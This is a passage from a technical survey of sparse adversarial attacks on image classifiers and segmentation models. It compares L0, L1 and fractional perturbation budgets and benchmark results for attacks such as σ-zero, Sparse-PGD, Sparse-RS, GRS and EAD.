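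For example, suppose that fully changing each of four pixels would reduce the lead by 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, and that the budget is 2. An L0 attacker changes the two most damaging pixels and removes 8 points. An L1 attacker can also remove at most 8, because any change to the third pixel would take budget away from a more damaging one. With a budget of 2.5, the L0 attacker still removes 8 points because it cannot use the extra half unit. At p = 1/2, the extra half unit allows a change of 0.25 to the third pixel, which brings the total to 8.5. Under L1, it allows a change of 0.5, which brings the total to 9.

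The image box is essential here as well. Without it, an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 would put it all into the most damaging pixel and remove 10 points. Yet the box hardly affects the volume of the set, so volume is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. By Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's volume formulas, for a 784-pixel MNIST image and a budget of 10, the box cuts off less than one part in 10^32 of the region that the limit on shares allows.

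Because neural networks are not linear, the exponent can matter even when all pixels are black or white. For example, a model might make an error once at least 25 black pixels have each brightened by 0.1. With a budget of 10, an attacker can brighten 10 pixels by that amount under L0 and 21 at p = 1/3, too few to cause the error. At p = 1/2, the attacker can brighten 31, which is enough.

### Grey pixels bring the difference back

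Suppose now that every pixel starts at 0.5, so a full change in either direction has size 0.5. That change still counts as 1 under L0, but it counts as 0.71 at p = 1/2 and 0.5 under L1. With a budget of 10, the attacker can fully change 10 pixels under L0, 14 at p = 1/2 and 20 under L1.

The worst-case damage to the linear classifier is no longer the same for every attacker. If all pixels matter equally, the L1 attacker does twice as much damage as the L0 attacker, and the attacker at p = 1/2 does about 40% more than the L0 attacker. Images of handwritten digits are close to the black and white case, because most of their pixels are nearly black or white, but ordinary photographs are not.

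This gap comes entirely from the unit of measurement. If each pixel contributed s_i^p to the total, where s_i is the share of its room used, a full change would contribute 1 at every exponent, however grey the pixel was. The inequality behind the nesting holds for shares too, so all the sets would have the same hull again and a linear classifier would suffer the same worst case. When a model on photographs looks more robust at p = 1/2 than under L1 for the same k, part of the reason may be that a large change to a grey pixel uses less of k under L1.

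### A middle ground between what and what?

It is tempting to describe fractional budgets as a middle ground between sparsity and smoothness. Whether that is right depends on what "smoothness" means.

An L0 budget counts every changed coordinate equally, however large the change, while an L1 budget counts each change in proportion to its size. A fractional budget, with p between 0 and 1, falls between the two, so a small change counts for less than a large one but for more than its proportional share.

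The description also holds for optimisation, with some reservations. The L0 count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a coordinate changes and then stays flat, so its gradient gives no direction for improvement. The p-th-power sum has a useful slope wherever an entry is not zero, although that slope causes problems near zero. Chartrand found that reconstructing signals with p below one generally takes longer than with L1 but much less time than with L0.

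Fractional budgets do not account for spatial smoothness, meaning how gradually a perturbation varies between neighbouring pixels. The p-th-power sum ignores the positions of the entries of δ, so rearranging them leaves it unchanged. If 100 pixels each become brighter by 0.1, the sum at p = 1/2 is 31.6 whether they form a 10 by 10 square or are scattered across the image. L0 and L1 also ignore position.

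A budget can reward spatial smoothness only if it depends on how neighbouring pixels differ. One option is to apply the formula to the differences between horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. If the bright square is away from the edge of the image, it has only 40 nonzero differences, all along its border, and the formula gives 12.6. The 100 scattered pixels have 400 nonzero differences if none of them touch, and the formula gives 126.

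Chartrand used a measure of this kind to reconstruct a test image for medical scanners, 256 pixels on a side. The image is made of flat regions, so its brightness changes at only 3,627 of its 65,536 pixels. With p = 1/2, ten simulated X-ray views were enough for an exact reconstruction, compared with 18 for L1. Lowering p further did not reduce the number of views needed. The result supports using exponents below one, but the flat regions in the reconstruction come from measuring differences between neighbouring pixels, so the L1 version produces them too.

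### What non-convex sets cost

Fractional sets, like L0 sets, are not convex, and this is their main mathematical inconvenience. With a budget of 1 at p = 1/2, an attacker can use (1, 0) or (0, 1), but not their average, (0.5, 0.5), which comes to 1.41. So a method that mixes two permitted perturbations can end up outside the budget. Optimisers can also get stuck, because the best nearby perturbation may be much worse than one that changes different pixels.

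The slope of the price is another difficulty. For an entry of size t it is

$$p\,t^{\,p-1},$$

which grows without limit as t approaches zero. At p = 1/2 the slope is 0.5 for an entry of 1, 5 for an entry of 0.01 and 50 for an entry of 0.0001. To a gradient method, an unchanged pixel looks infinitely expensive to touch, even though a small change to it is affordable. A coordinate that reaches zero too early therefore tends to stay there.

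The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε that makes the formula less steep near zero. Chartrand replaced |u| with √(u² + ε²), starting with ε at 0.01 and shrinking it by 5% every 100 steps. Yang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Towards an efficient approach for the nonconvex ℓₚ-ball projection*, add ε to each entry instead. They had to design a rule for reducing ε, because the method converges slowly if ε shrinks too slowly, and their proof of convergence depends on how fast it shrinks.

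Many attacks also need a projection: after a step that increases the model's error, they move any perturbation that exceeds the budget to the nearest one within it. When p is below 1, there may be no single nearest one. For example, with a budget of 1, the nearest permitted perturbation to (1, 1) under L1 is (0.5, 0.5). At p = 1/2, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally near, so the attacker has to choose between two quite different perturbations.

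With thousands of coordinates, the number of such choices becomes enormous. Wang and colleagues describe the projection as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Practical algorithms approximate the fractional set with a sequence of weighted L1 sets, which are easy to project onto. They find a point that small adjustments cannot improve, though it may not be the best one.

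Finding the best step for a linear approximation of the model is easy by comparison. Wang and colleagues prove that the attacker should spend the whole budget on the single coordinate with the steepest gradient. But their theorem leaves out the image box, which limits each pixel to valid values. With a budget of 10 at p = 1/2, the attacker would have to change one pixel by 100. Once the box applies, the attacker has to combine many smaller changes. If some pixels can change more than others before reaching their limits, their full changes also use different amounts of the budget, and choosing among them becomes a packing problem.

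### The dispute over high-dimensional distances

Fractional distances have also been used to compare data points. A common way to classify a record is to find the most similar records in a database and copy their label. This works poorly if all records are about equally far away, which tends to happen when they have many coordinates.

Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, proposed exponents below one as a remedy. They looked at the relative contrast, which is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. If the nearest point is at distance 10 and the farthest at 12, the contrast is 0.2. For two random points with d independent coordinates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, they showed that the contrast of their distances from the origin is on average about

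$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{d}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2p+1}}$$

when d is large, where C is a constant. Smaller exponents do give more contrast, and the team also reported better results when they used fractional distances to sort data into clusters.

By the same formula, going from L1 to p = 1/2 raises the contrast by only 22%, and no exponent can raise it by more than 73%. The contrast falls as 1/√d for every exponent, where d is the number of coordinates, so tripling d cancels even a 73% gain.

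Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional Norms and Quasinorms Do Not Help to Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality*, tested whether the extra contrast is useful by running nearest-neighbour classifiers on 37 classification tasks with eight exponents from 0.01 to infinity. The results for p = 1/2, L1 and L2 were statistically indistinguishable in their main tests. In pairwise comparisons, L2 was often slightly worse, but p = 1/2 and L1 never differed significantly. The exponent 0.01 gave the greatest contrast but some of the worst classification results, so contrast was not a good predictor of accuracy.

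Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, explain much of the disagreement. They study random points with independent coordinates that all follow the same distribution. If values very close to zero are rare enough, the lengths of the points cluster around a typical value as the number of coordinates grows, whatever the exponent. This result covers the evenly spread data that Aggarwal and colleagues analysed. If a coordinate has some chance of being exactly zero, a small enough exponent keeps the lengths spread out, because the length then depends almost entirely on the number of nonzero entries. This effect is fragile, and in simulations replacing the zeros with 0.001 brought the clustering back.

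These results concern distances between different records, whereas a threat model limits the distance between a picture and its own altered copy. The attacker also chooses the perturbation, so the typical behaviour of random points is a poor guide to which one will be used. Sparse perturbations do contain many exact zeros, but the advantage that fractional distances have on such data comes from the outer exponent 1/p. If one perturbation has 500 entries equal to 1 and another has 505, with zeros elsewhere, their p-th-power sums differ by 1% at every exponent. At p = 1/100, the fractional distance raises each sum to the hundredth power, so the two distances differ by a factor of 2.7. A budget on the p-th-power sum omits the outer exponent and therefore loses the extra contrast.

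## Attack experiments that limit the number of changed pixels (L0)

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss fastest, then projects the result back into the set of allowed perturbations. PGD works well when the limit is on the perturbation's L2 or L-infinity norm, but poorly when the limit is on the number of changed pixels.

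### Why small gradient steps fail

Much of the trouble comes from the projection onto the nearest perturbation with at most k changed pixels, which keeps the k largest changes and erases the rest. Suppose the budget is two pixels, and the attack has so far changed one by 0.8 and another by 0.6. The next step changes a third, more damaging pixel by 0.1, but the projection erases that change. The third pixel can replace one of the first two only if a single step changes it by more than 0.6. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) therefore describes the direct L0 version of PGD as very likely to get stuck.

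A minimum-distance attack has to minimise the number of changed pixels, which has no useful gradient. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the smallest set of changes that works is NP-hard.

Larger steps don't solve this, because a gradient only predicts the effect of small changes, and an L0 attacker usually pushes a pixel to the edge of its range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the error. Let m be the margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and let g be its gradient at one pixel. If the attacker changes that pixel by v, then

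$$\big|\,\Delta m - g\cdot v\,\big|\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\, C ,$$

where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes as the pixel changes. For a tiny v the error would be tiny too, but for a full change it can be as large as the predicted effect.

The paper also measured how accurate the predictions are partway through a search. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On two of the ImageNet models, changing the pixels that the gradient ranked in the top 0.1% should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

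### Early attacks

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) built a perturbation two pixels at a time. Their method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), calculates how brightening each pixel would change the network's score for every label. It then looks for pixels that raise the score of a chosen wrong label and lower the total for all the others. Few single pixels do both, so the attack works with pairs. In one example from the paper, the first pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 and the others' total at 0.1, while the second lowers them at rates of 0.5 and 6. Together they raise the target's score at 4.5 and lower the others' total at 5.9. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recalculates the gradients and picks another pair.

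Papernot and colleagues tried to get each of 30,000 MNIST digits misclassified as each of the nine other digits by brightening at most 14.5% of the pixels. They succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Darkening pixels worked only 64.7% of the time. In the MNIST tests in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), variants of the attack reduced the average number of changed pixels from about 44 to about 35.

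JSMA never undoes a choice, and this weakens the attack. GreedyPixel, a recent attack, is similarly inflexible because it sets its pixel order at the start. In 2026 tests reported in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, GreedyPixel left a standard CIFAR-10 model with 36.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 10 pixels, while attacks that could swap pixels in and out reduced the same model to 0.1%.

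The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, works in the opposite direction, starting from a dense L2 perturbation and pruning it. It multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to decide which changes to keep. The one-pixel attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai uses differential evolution, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them at random and retains those that most worsen the model's scores.

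According to *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), SparseFool approximates the boundary between two labels as flat and looks for a change with a small L1 norm that crosses it. The method does not directly limit the number of changed pixels. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on a robust CIFAR-10 model, the median perturbation changed all 3,072 channel values.

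Croce and Hein proposed two attacks in 2019. PGD0 is the direct L0 version of PGD described above. CornerSearch uses no gradients and instead tries changes at every pixel, then selects a subset to combine. Zhong and Liu later ran both on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels. On a standard network, PGD0 reduced robust accuracy to 0.4% and CornerSearch to 1.2%, compared with 17.5% for SparseFool. But on eight models trained to withstand L2 or L-infinity perturbations, robust accuracy was still between 17% and 32% under PGD0 and between 27% and 44% under CornerSearch. A combination of newer attacks reduced it to between 5% and 14% on the same models. For 1,000 images, CornerSearch took about 10 hours and PGD0 12.5 hours, while one run of Zhong and Liu's own attack took about 42 minutes.

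### σ-zero: a smooth version of the count

To minimise the count, Cinà and colleagues replace it with a formula that has a useful gradient:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001 .$$

A change of 1 contributes 0.999 to this sum and a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91, so both count as nearly one full change. A change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and an unchanged value contributes nothing.

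This formula is flat at zero, unlike the p-th-power sum with p below one. Its slope peaks at a change of about 0.018 and is almost zero at a change of 1. Minimising the formula therefore pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones.

The attack minimises

$$L(x+\delta)+\frac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta),$$

where d is the number of channel values in the image. L is zero if the model misclassifies the image. Otherwise it is 1 plus the correct label's lead over its closest rival. Since the second term can never exceed 1, the attack first has to cause an error, and only then does it pay to reduce the number of changes. This removes the need to tune a weight between the two aims for each image.

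The smooth formula alone produces many tiny changes that are not exactly zero, and the true count includes every one of them. σ-zero therefore erases all changes below a threshold after each step. One step goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 in absolute value.
2. Move against the gradient, and clip the result to valid pixel values.
3. Set every change smaller than the threshold, initially 0.3, to zero.
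4. Raise the threshold slightly if the model now errs, or lower it slightly if it doesn't.

The step size starts at 1, and both it and the adjustments to the threshold shrink over the run. The attack returns the sparsest successful perturbation it found. In an ablation on a robust CIFAR-10 model, the full method changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values, while stripped-down versions changed more than 3,000.

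The table compares σ-zero with two other minimum-distance attacks, each run for 1,000 steps. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the model misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Fast Minimum Norm (FMN) is a quick gradient method designed for several distances. The first three columns of results give the median number of changed channel values, not pixels.

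| Model | σ-zero | Brendel-Bethge | FMN | Seconds per image, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 11 | 16 | 26 | 0.7 / 4.7 / 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 training | 32 | 34 | 52 | 0.4 / 5.3 / 0.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1.2 / 232 / 0.7 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity training | 23 | 31 | 58 | 5.7 / 178 / 4.3 |

On the standard ImageNet model, changing 5 of 150,528 values was enough to cause misclassification for half of the images. σ-zero found a successful perturbation for every image on all the models in the table. The Brendel-Bethge attack came close to σ-zero's results but took up to 200 times as long. Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with PDPGD, Matyasko and Chau's attack. PDPGD can use the exponent 1/2 as a stand-in for the count of changed values, but it does not set the smallest changes exactly to zero.

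### Sparse-PGD: separating where from how much

Zhong and Liu instead fix a budget of k pixels and split the perturbation into two parts:

$$\delta = p\odot m .$$

The magnitudes p hold a possible colour change for every pixel. The mask m is 1 for the pixels that the attack changes and 0 for the rest. Multiplying p by m, pixel by pixel, gives the perturbation.

Updating the magnitudes is easy because their only constraint is that the perturbed pixel values stay in the valid range. Each magnitude moves by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in an ordinary L-infinity attack. The mask is harder to update because its entries must be 0 or 1. Sparse-PGD keeps a continuous score for every pixel, updates the scores by gradient steps, and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.

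Keeping the scores avoids the problem that stops PGD0, which erases an unselected pixel's progress after every step. Suppose the budget is two pixels, and three pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The third is outside the mask, but if each step adds 0.04 to its score and the other scores don't change, it replaces the second pixel after three steps.

Choosing the top k scores has no useful gradient, so when the attack calculates how to update the scores, it treats the mask as their sigmoid, a smooth function with values between 0 and 1. Small changes to the scores often leave the mask unchanged. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the model still classifies the image correctly, the attack replaces all the scores with random ones.

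The gradient for the magnitudes has two versions. The projected gradient uses the true mask, so only the k selected pixels change colour. The unprojected gradient weights every pixel by its smooth score, so pixels outside the mask also develop damaging colours before they are needed. The projected version makes better use of the current pixels, while the unprojected one explores more, and which is stronger depends on the model. On one CIFAR-10 model with L-infinity training, the projected version left 9.1% robust accuracy at 20 pixels and the unprojected version left 14.6%. On a model with L2 training from the same research group, the unprojected version was stronger, leaving 5.8% compared with 6.3% for the projected version.

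Both versions reduced a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 0.0% at that budget. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, changing 200 pixels lowered a standard model's accuracy from 83.0% to 0.2% with the projected gradient and 0.4% with the unprojected one. Models trained against L1 perturbations kept more of their accuracy, about 18% on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu also adapted the method to whole rows and patches, and used it to train models.

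### Sparse-RS: search without gradients

Sparse-RS, the black-box attack by Croce and colleagues, needs only the model's scores. It starts by picking k random pixels and setting each of their colour channels to 0 or 1 at random, which allows eight possible colours. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for other random ones, colours the new ones the same way, and queries the model. It keeps the change only if the loss has moved in the attacker's favour. The number of pixels swapped per step shrinks during the search.

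Keeping only improvements makes the search much faster, even with so many possible sets of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simple model of a CIFAR-10 image in which 50 of the 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker. The attack can change up to 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of them are useful ones. A search that accepts every new set would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

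Cinà and colleagues counted queries on real models, with a limit of 2,000 per image and a budget of 100 channel values on ImageNet. Against a standard model, Sparse-RS used 390 queries on average and raised the error rate to 89.3%. Against the most robust of the four models tested, it used 1,170 and reached only 45.9%. σ-zero reached 99.7% on the standard model with 190 passes through the network and 78.8% on the robust one with 490, but half of those passes were gradient calculations, which a black-box attacker can't make.

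A longer search helps Sparse-RS considerably. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD did much better than Sparse-RS on most models with fewer than about 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, Sparse-RS was ahead on models with L-infinity training and was still improving. The stronger attack also depends on the pixel budget. In the 2026 pixel tests on a standard ImageNet model, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 20.0% at 20 pixels, and projected Sparse-PGD reduced it to 23.9%. At 100 pixels, Sparse-RS reduced it to 1.7% and Sparse-PGD to 0.3%. Zhong and Liu's explanation is that a random search has fewer combinations to cover when the budget is small.

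Attackers who cannot query the target have to rely on perturbations transferring from another network. In Zhong and Liu's test, 20-pixel perturbations made on one standard CIFAR-10 network fooled a network with a different design 57% of the time with unprojected Sparse-PGD and 37% with Sparse-RS. These runs were evidently weaker than the main experiments, because the perturbations fooled the network they were made on only 53% and 33% of the time, respectively.

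### What an ensemble adds

Because different attacks fail on different models, Zhong and Liu combined both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack runs for 10,000 steps, but only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds.

The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Budgets are in pixels. The last column is for GRS, an attack the paper introduces.

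| Model and budget | PGD0 | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD (projected / unprojected) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 5 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 8.7 / 18.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training, 20 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 9.4 / 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training, 20 | 15.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 / 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD training, 20 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 84.0 / 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
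| ImageNet, standard, 50 | 48.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 / 21.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity training, 50 | 55.1 | 37.2 | 30.5 / 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

In these rows the ensemble is only 0.1 to 2.1 points better than its best member. It is useful mainly because the tester doesn't have to know in advance which member will be best. Testing the fourth model with Sparse-PGD alone would have given a robust accuracy of at least 80%, about 19 points too high. The ensemble takes longer to run than a single attack, and Zhong and Liu's full ensemble took about two and a half hours for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

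σ-zero does badly here on CIFAR-10, although Cinà and colleagues found it the strongest attack in 17 of 18 fixed-budget comparisons with PGD0, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. The two results are compatible because they use different units. σ-zero minimises the number of changed channel values, so it has no reason to concentrate them in a few pixels. The runs were also longer in the pixel tests, at 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 for the gradient attacks, and σ-zero minimises the count instead of aiming for a given budget. On two robust ImageNet models at 50 pixels, σ-zero was about as strong as the ensemble.

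GRS (Gradient-guided Random Search) combines the two approaches. Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps only swaps that actually improve the attack, but it uses the gradient to suggest them. In the paper's measurements on four robust ImageNet models, the gradient's ranking of pixels to add barely predicted their true effect (rank correlation 0.06 to 0.12), while its ranking of pixels to remove was much more accurate (0.63 to 0.65). On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the sign of the gradient picked the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. GRS therefore sets colours by the sign, follows the removal ranking closely, and follows the addition ranking only loosely.

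On 17 of 18 main settings, GRS was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it, and on eight the advantage was statistically significant. The exception was the L2-trained CIFAR-10 model in the table. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5 times as fast as Sparse-AutoAttack's three component attacks run in full. Keeping only the swaps that improved the attack mattered most. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy was 9 to 29 points higher.

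### How weak attacks overstated robustness

The clearest case is a CIFAR-10 model that Zhong and Liu trained on perturbations made by PGD0. It classified 90.0% of unaltered images correctly. With 20 changed pixels allowed, its robust accuracy was:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| SparseFool | 85.1% |
| PGD0 | 61.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 37.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 27.3% |
| CornerSearch (1,000 images) | 24.1% |
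| Sparse-RS | 4.9% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 4.5% |

This model withstood almost no 20-pixel perturbations, but anyone who tested it with the attack used to train it would have concluded that it withstood most of them.

Training on a stronger attack produced a smaller version of the same problem. A model trained with Sparse-PGD kept about 75% accuracy under either version of that attack but only 36.2% under Sparse-RS. This is usually called gradient masking. Damaging changes still exist, but the model's gradients no longer point towards them. Consistent with this, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured a correlation of −0.29 between the predicted and true effects of changing another pixel in the same model, so following the gradient was worse than ignoring it.

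Even the ensemble's figures are too high. On a sample of 2,000 images, this model had 35.2% robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack, but GRS broke 66 images that the ensemble had missed. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowered the figure to 31.9%. For the standard and the L2- and L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models, the same correction was at most about 3 points.

### Adding a cap on each change

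A few pixels in extreme colours are easy to see, so some attacks also limit how much each pixel may change. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, penalise the number of changed pixels and cap the size of each change, for instance at 0.05. They start with a penalty so heavy that almost nothing changes, then relax it in stages, starting each stage from the sparse result of the previous one. They also limit how much the number of changed pixels can grow at each stage. In targeted attacks, their method needed 43% fewer changes than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet, while the largest change to any pixel was similar.

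Capping the change to each pixel value weakens the attacker when only a few pixels can be changed. Zhong and Liu confined the changes to a circle of 208 pixels on the 100-class ImageNet subset. A standard model kept 44.2% robust accuracy when each value could change by at most 8/255, but only 8.8% with a cap of 64/255. When the changes were confined to a letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels, a cap of 8/255 reduced robust accuracy to 2.0%.

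### Segmentation

Sparse attacks also work on semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a scene as road, person, traffic sign and so on. In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker sees only these labels, not scores, and can make 1,000 queries per image. They aim to change about 5% of the pixels, far more than the 0.1% in a 50-pixel attack on ImageNet.

SegPAR divides the image into the regions that the model initially assigns to each class. A small network, trained by trial and error during the attack, then picks pixels within each region and sets their channels to 0 or 255. Song and colleagues found that an earlier method used too many queries on a few easy regions. That method's reward also counted every label that changed, even when a wrong label returned to its pre-attack value. If a new perturbation alters 300 intact labels but restores 200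 that the attack had already altered, the earlier reward counts 500 successes, while SegPAR's counts a gain of 100.

The usual accuracy measure for segmentation divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by their combined area, then averages over the classes. On 100 Cityscapes street scenes, SegPAR lowered the PSPNet model's score from 0.793 to 0.057 by changing 3.5% of the pixels. An adapted version of Sparse-RS lowered it to 0.139 by changing 4.9%. The scores of two models based on transformers, a newer network design, fell less, from 0.802 to 0.341 and from 0.780 to 0.481.

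SegPAR often did better than PGD0 and came close to Sparse-PGD, although both use gradients. However, Song and colleagues gave the gradient attacks only 200 steps at each pixel budget, a fiftieth of the steps Sparse-PGD runs in Sparse-AutoAttack. They conclude that segmentation still needs stronger white-box attacks, so the scores of the more resistant models may well be too high.

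## Attack experiments that limit the total change (L1)

Attacks under an L1 budget tend to find sparse perturbations, even though the budget does not limit how many values change. Researchers often use L1 as a stand-in for the L0 count.

### Why L1 budgets favour sparse changes

Part of the sparsity comes from the gradient step. Write g for the gradient of the loss. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, and within an L1 budget of ε the largest possible rise is

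$$\varepsilon\cdot\max_i |g_i| .$$

To increase the loss as much as possible, the attacker uses the whole L1 budget on the coordinate with the steepest gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, −2, 1, 0.5) and the budget is 1. Raising the first value by 1 increases the loss by 3, while moving each of the four values by 0.25 in the direction that increases the loss adds only about 1.6.

The projection adds to the effect. To bring a perturbation v back within the budget, it subtracts the same constant λ from the size of every entry and sets any entry smaller than λ to zero:

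$$\delta_i=\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0).$$

For example, the absolute values of the entries in v = (0.9, 0.7, −0.15, 0.1) sum to 1.85, which exceeds a budget of 1 by 0.85. Sharing this excess equally would shrink each entry by about 0.21, but the last two are smaller than that, so they become zero. The first two sum to 1.6, so each must shrink by 0.3 to meet the budget, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). An L2 projection would multiply all four entries by the same factor and leave none of them at zero.

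This projection can keep small new changes that an L0 projection would erase. If the next step moves the third value by 0.09, the total is 1.09 and the projection subtracts 0.03 from each of the three nonzero entries, giving (0.57, 0.37, 0.06, 0). An L0 projection with a budget of two would have reset the third entry to zero.

### EAD: a penalty on the total change

An early attack built around the L1 distance came from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*. The elastic-net attack, as the method is called, minimises

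$$c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\beta\,\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The term f is positive until the model predicts the attacker's chosen wrong label, and c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the perturbation. When β = 0, this is the formula for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. After each gradient step, EAD shrinks every change by β and sets any change smaller than β to zero. This is the same operation as the L1 projection, but with a fixed constant.

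The shrinking step was essential. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered EAD's average L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6. When Chen and colleagues minimised the same formula with the Carlini-Wagner optimiser, which has no shrinking step, the same increase in β lowered the distance only from 22.5 to 22.3.

The table gives average distances for targeted attacks on undefended models. Both attacks succeeded every time.

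| Test set and attack | L1 | L2 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, EAD | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

On ImageNet, EAD needed less than a fifth of the total change, but its largest single change was about ten times as big. Each attack does better on the distance it was built to minimise, so the table doesn't show that one of them is stronger overall.

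EAD's perturbations did transfer better than the Carlini-Wagner attack's in one test. Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on an undefended MNIST network and tried the results on a network trained with defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on its own label probabilities. With each attack at its best settings, EAD fooled the distilled network almost 99% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner attack almost 88%.

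### SLIDE: moving more than one value at a time

EAD is slow because it repeats its search nine times to find a good c. PGD is much faster, but its steepest step under L1 changes only one input value. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) therefore introduces SLIDE (Sparse L1 Descent), which changes many values per step.

SLIDE selects the values with the largest gradients, by default the top 1% (31 values on CIFAR-10). It moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result onto the L1 budget. It skips values already at 0 or 1 if the step would push them outside the valid range.

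On undefended models, SLIDE raised the loss far more than single-value steps did. It also nearly matched EAD. With an L1 budget of about 7.8, a CIFAR-10 model with L-infinity training kept 19.4% robust accuracy under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD. A model with L1 training kept 66.6% under either attack.

Both attacks depend on gradients, however, so they can overestimate a model's robustness. An MNIST model trained against L-infinity attacks kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced this gap to the model's first layer, which largely ignores a pixel until its brightness passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L1 attacker can push some of them past that threshold, but the gradient doesn't show which ones would help.

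### L1-APGD and the image box

SLIDE projects onto the L1 budget first and then clips the picture to valid pixel values. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed that this order wastes part of the budget.

If the first pixel in the earlier example, v = (0.9, 0.7, −0.15, 0.1), starts at 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2. The other pixels have enough room for their changes. Projecting gives (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) as before, and clipping to the image box then cuts the first entry to 0.2. The final perturbation, (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0), uses only 0.6 of a budget of 1, even though the projection removed two useful changes to stay within that budget.

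The exact projection handles both limits at once. If rᵢ is the room that value i has in the direction of its change, then

$$|\delta_i|=\min\big(\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),\;r_i\big),$$

with λ chosen so that the sizes add up to the budget. If they fit within the budget even at λ = 0, the projection subtracts nothing. In the example λ is 0.05, and the result is (0.2, 0.65, −0.1, 0.05), which uses the whole budget. Finding λ requires sorting the entries and takes about as long as the ordinary projection.

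Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection always uses at least as much of the budget as projecting and then clipping. In their simulations, projecting and clipping left the most budget unused when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, and SLIDE changes 31 by default.

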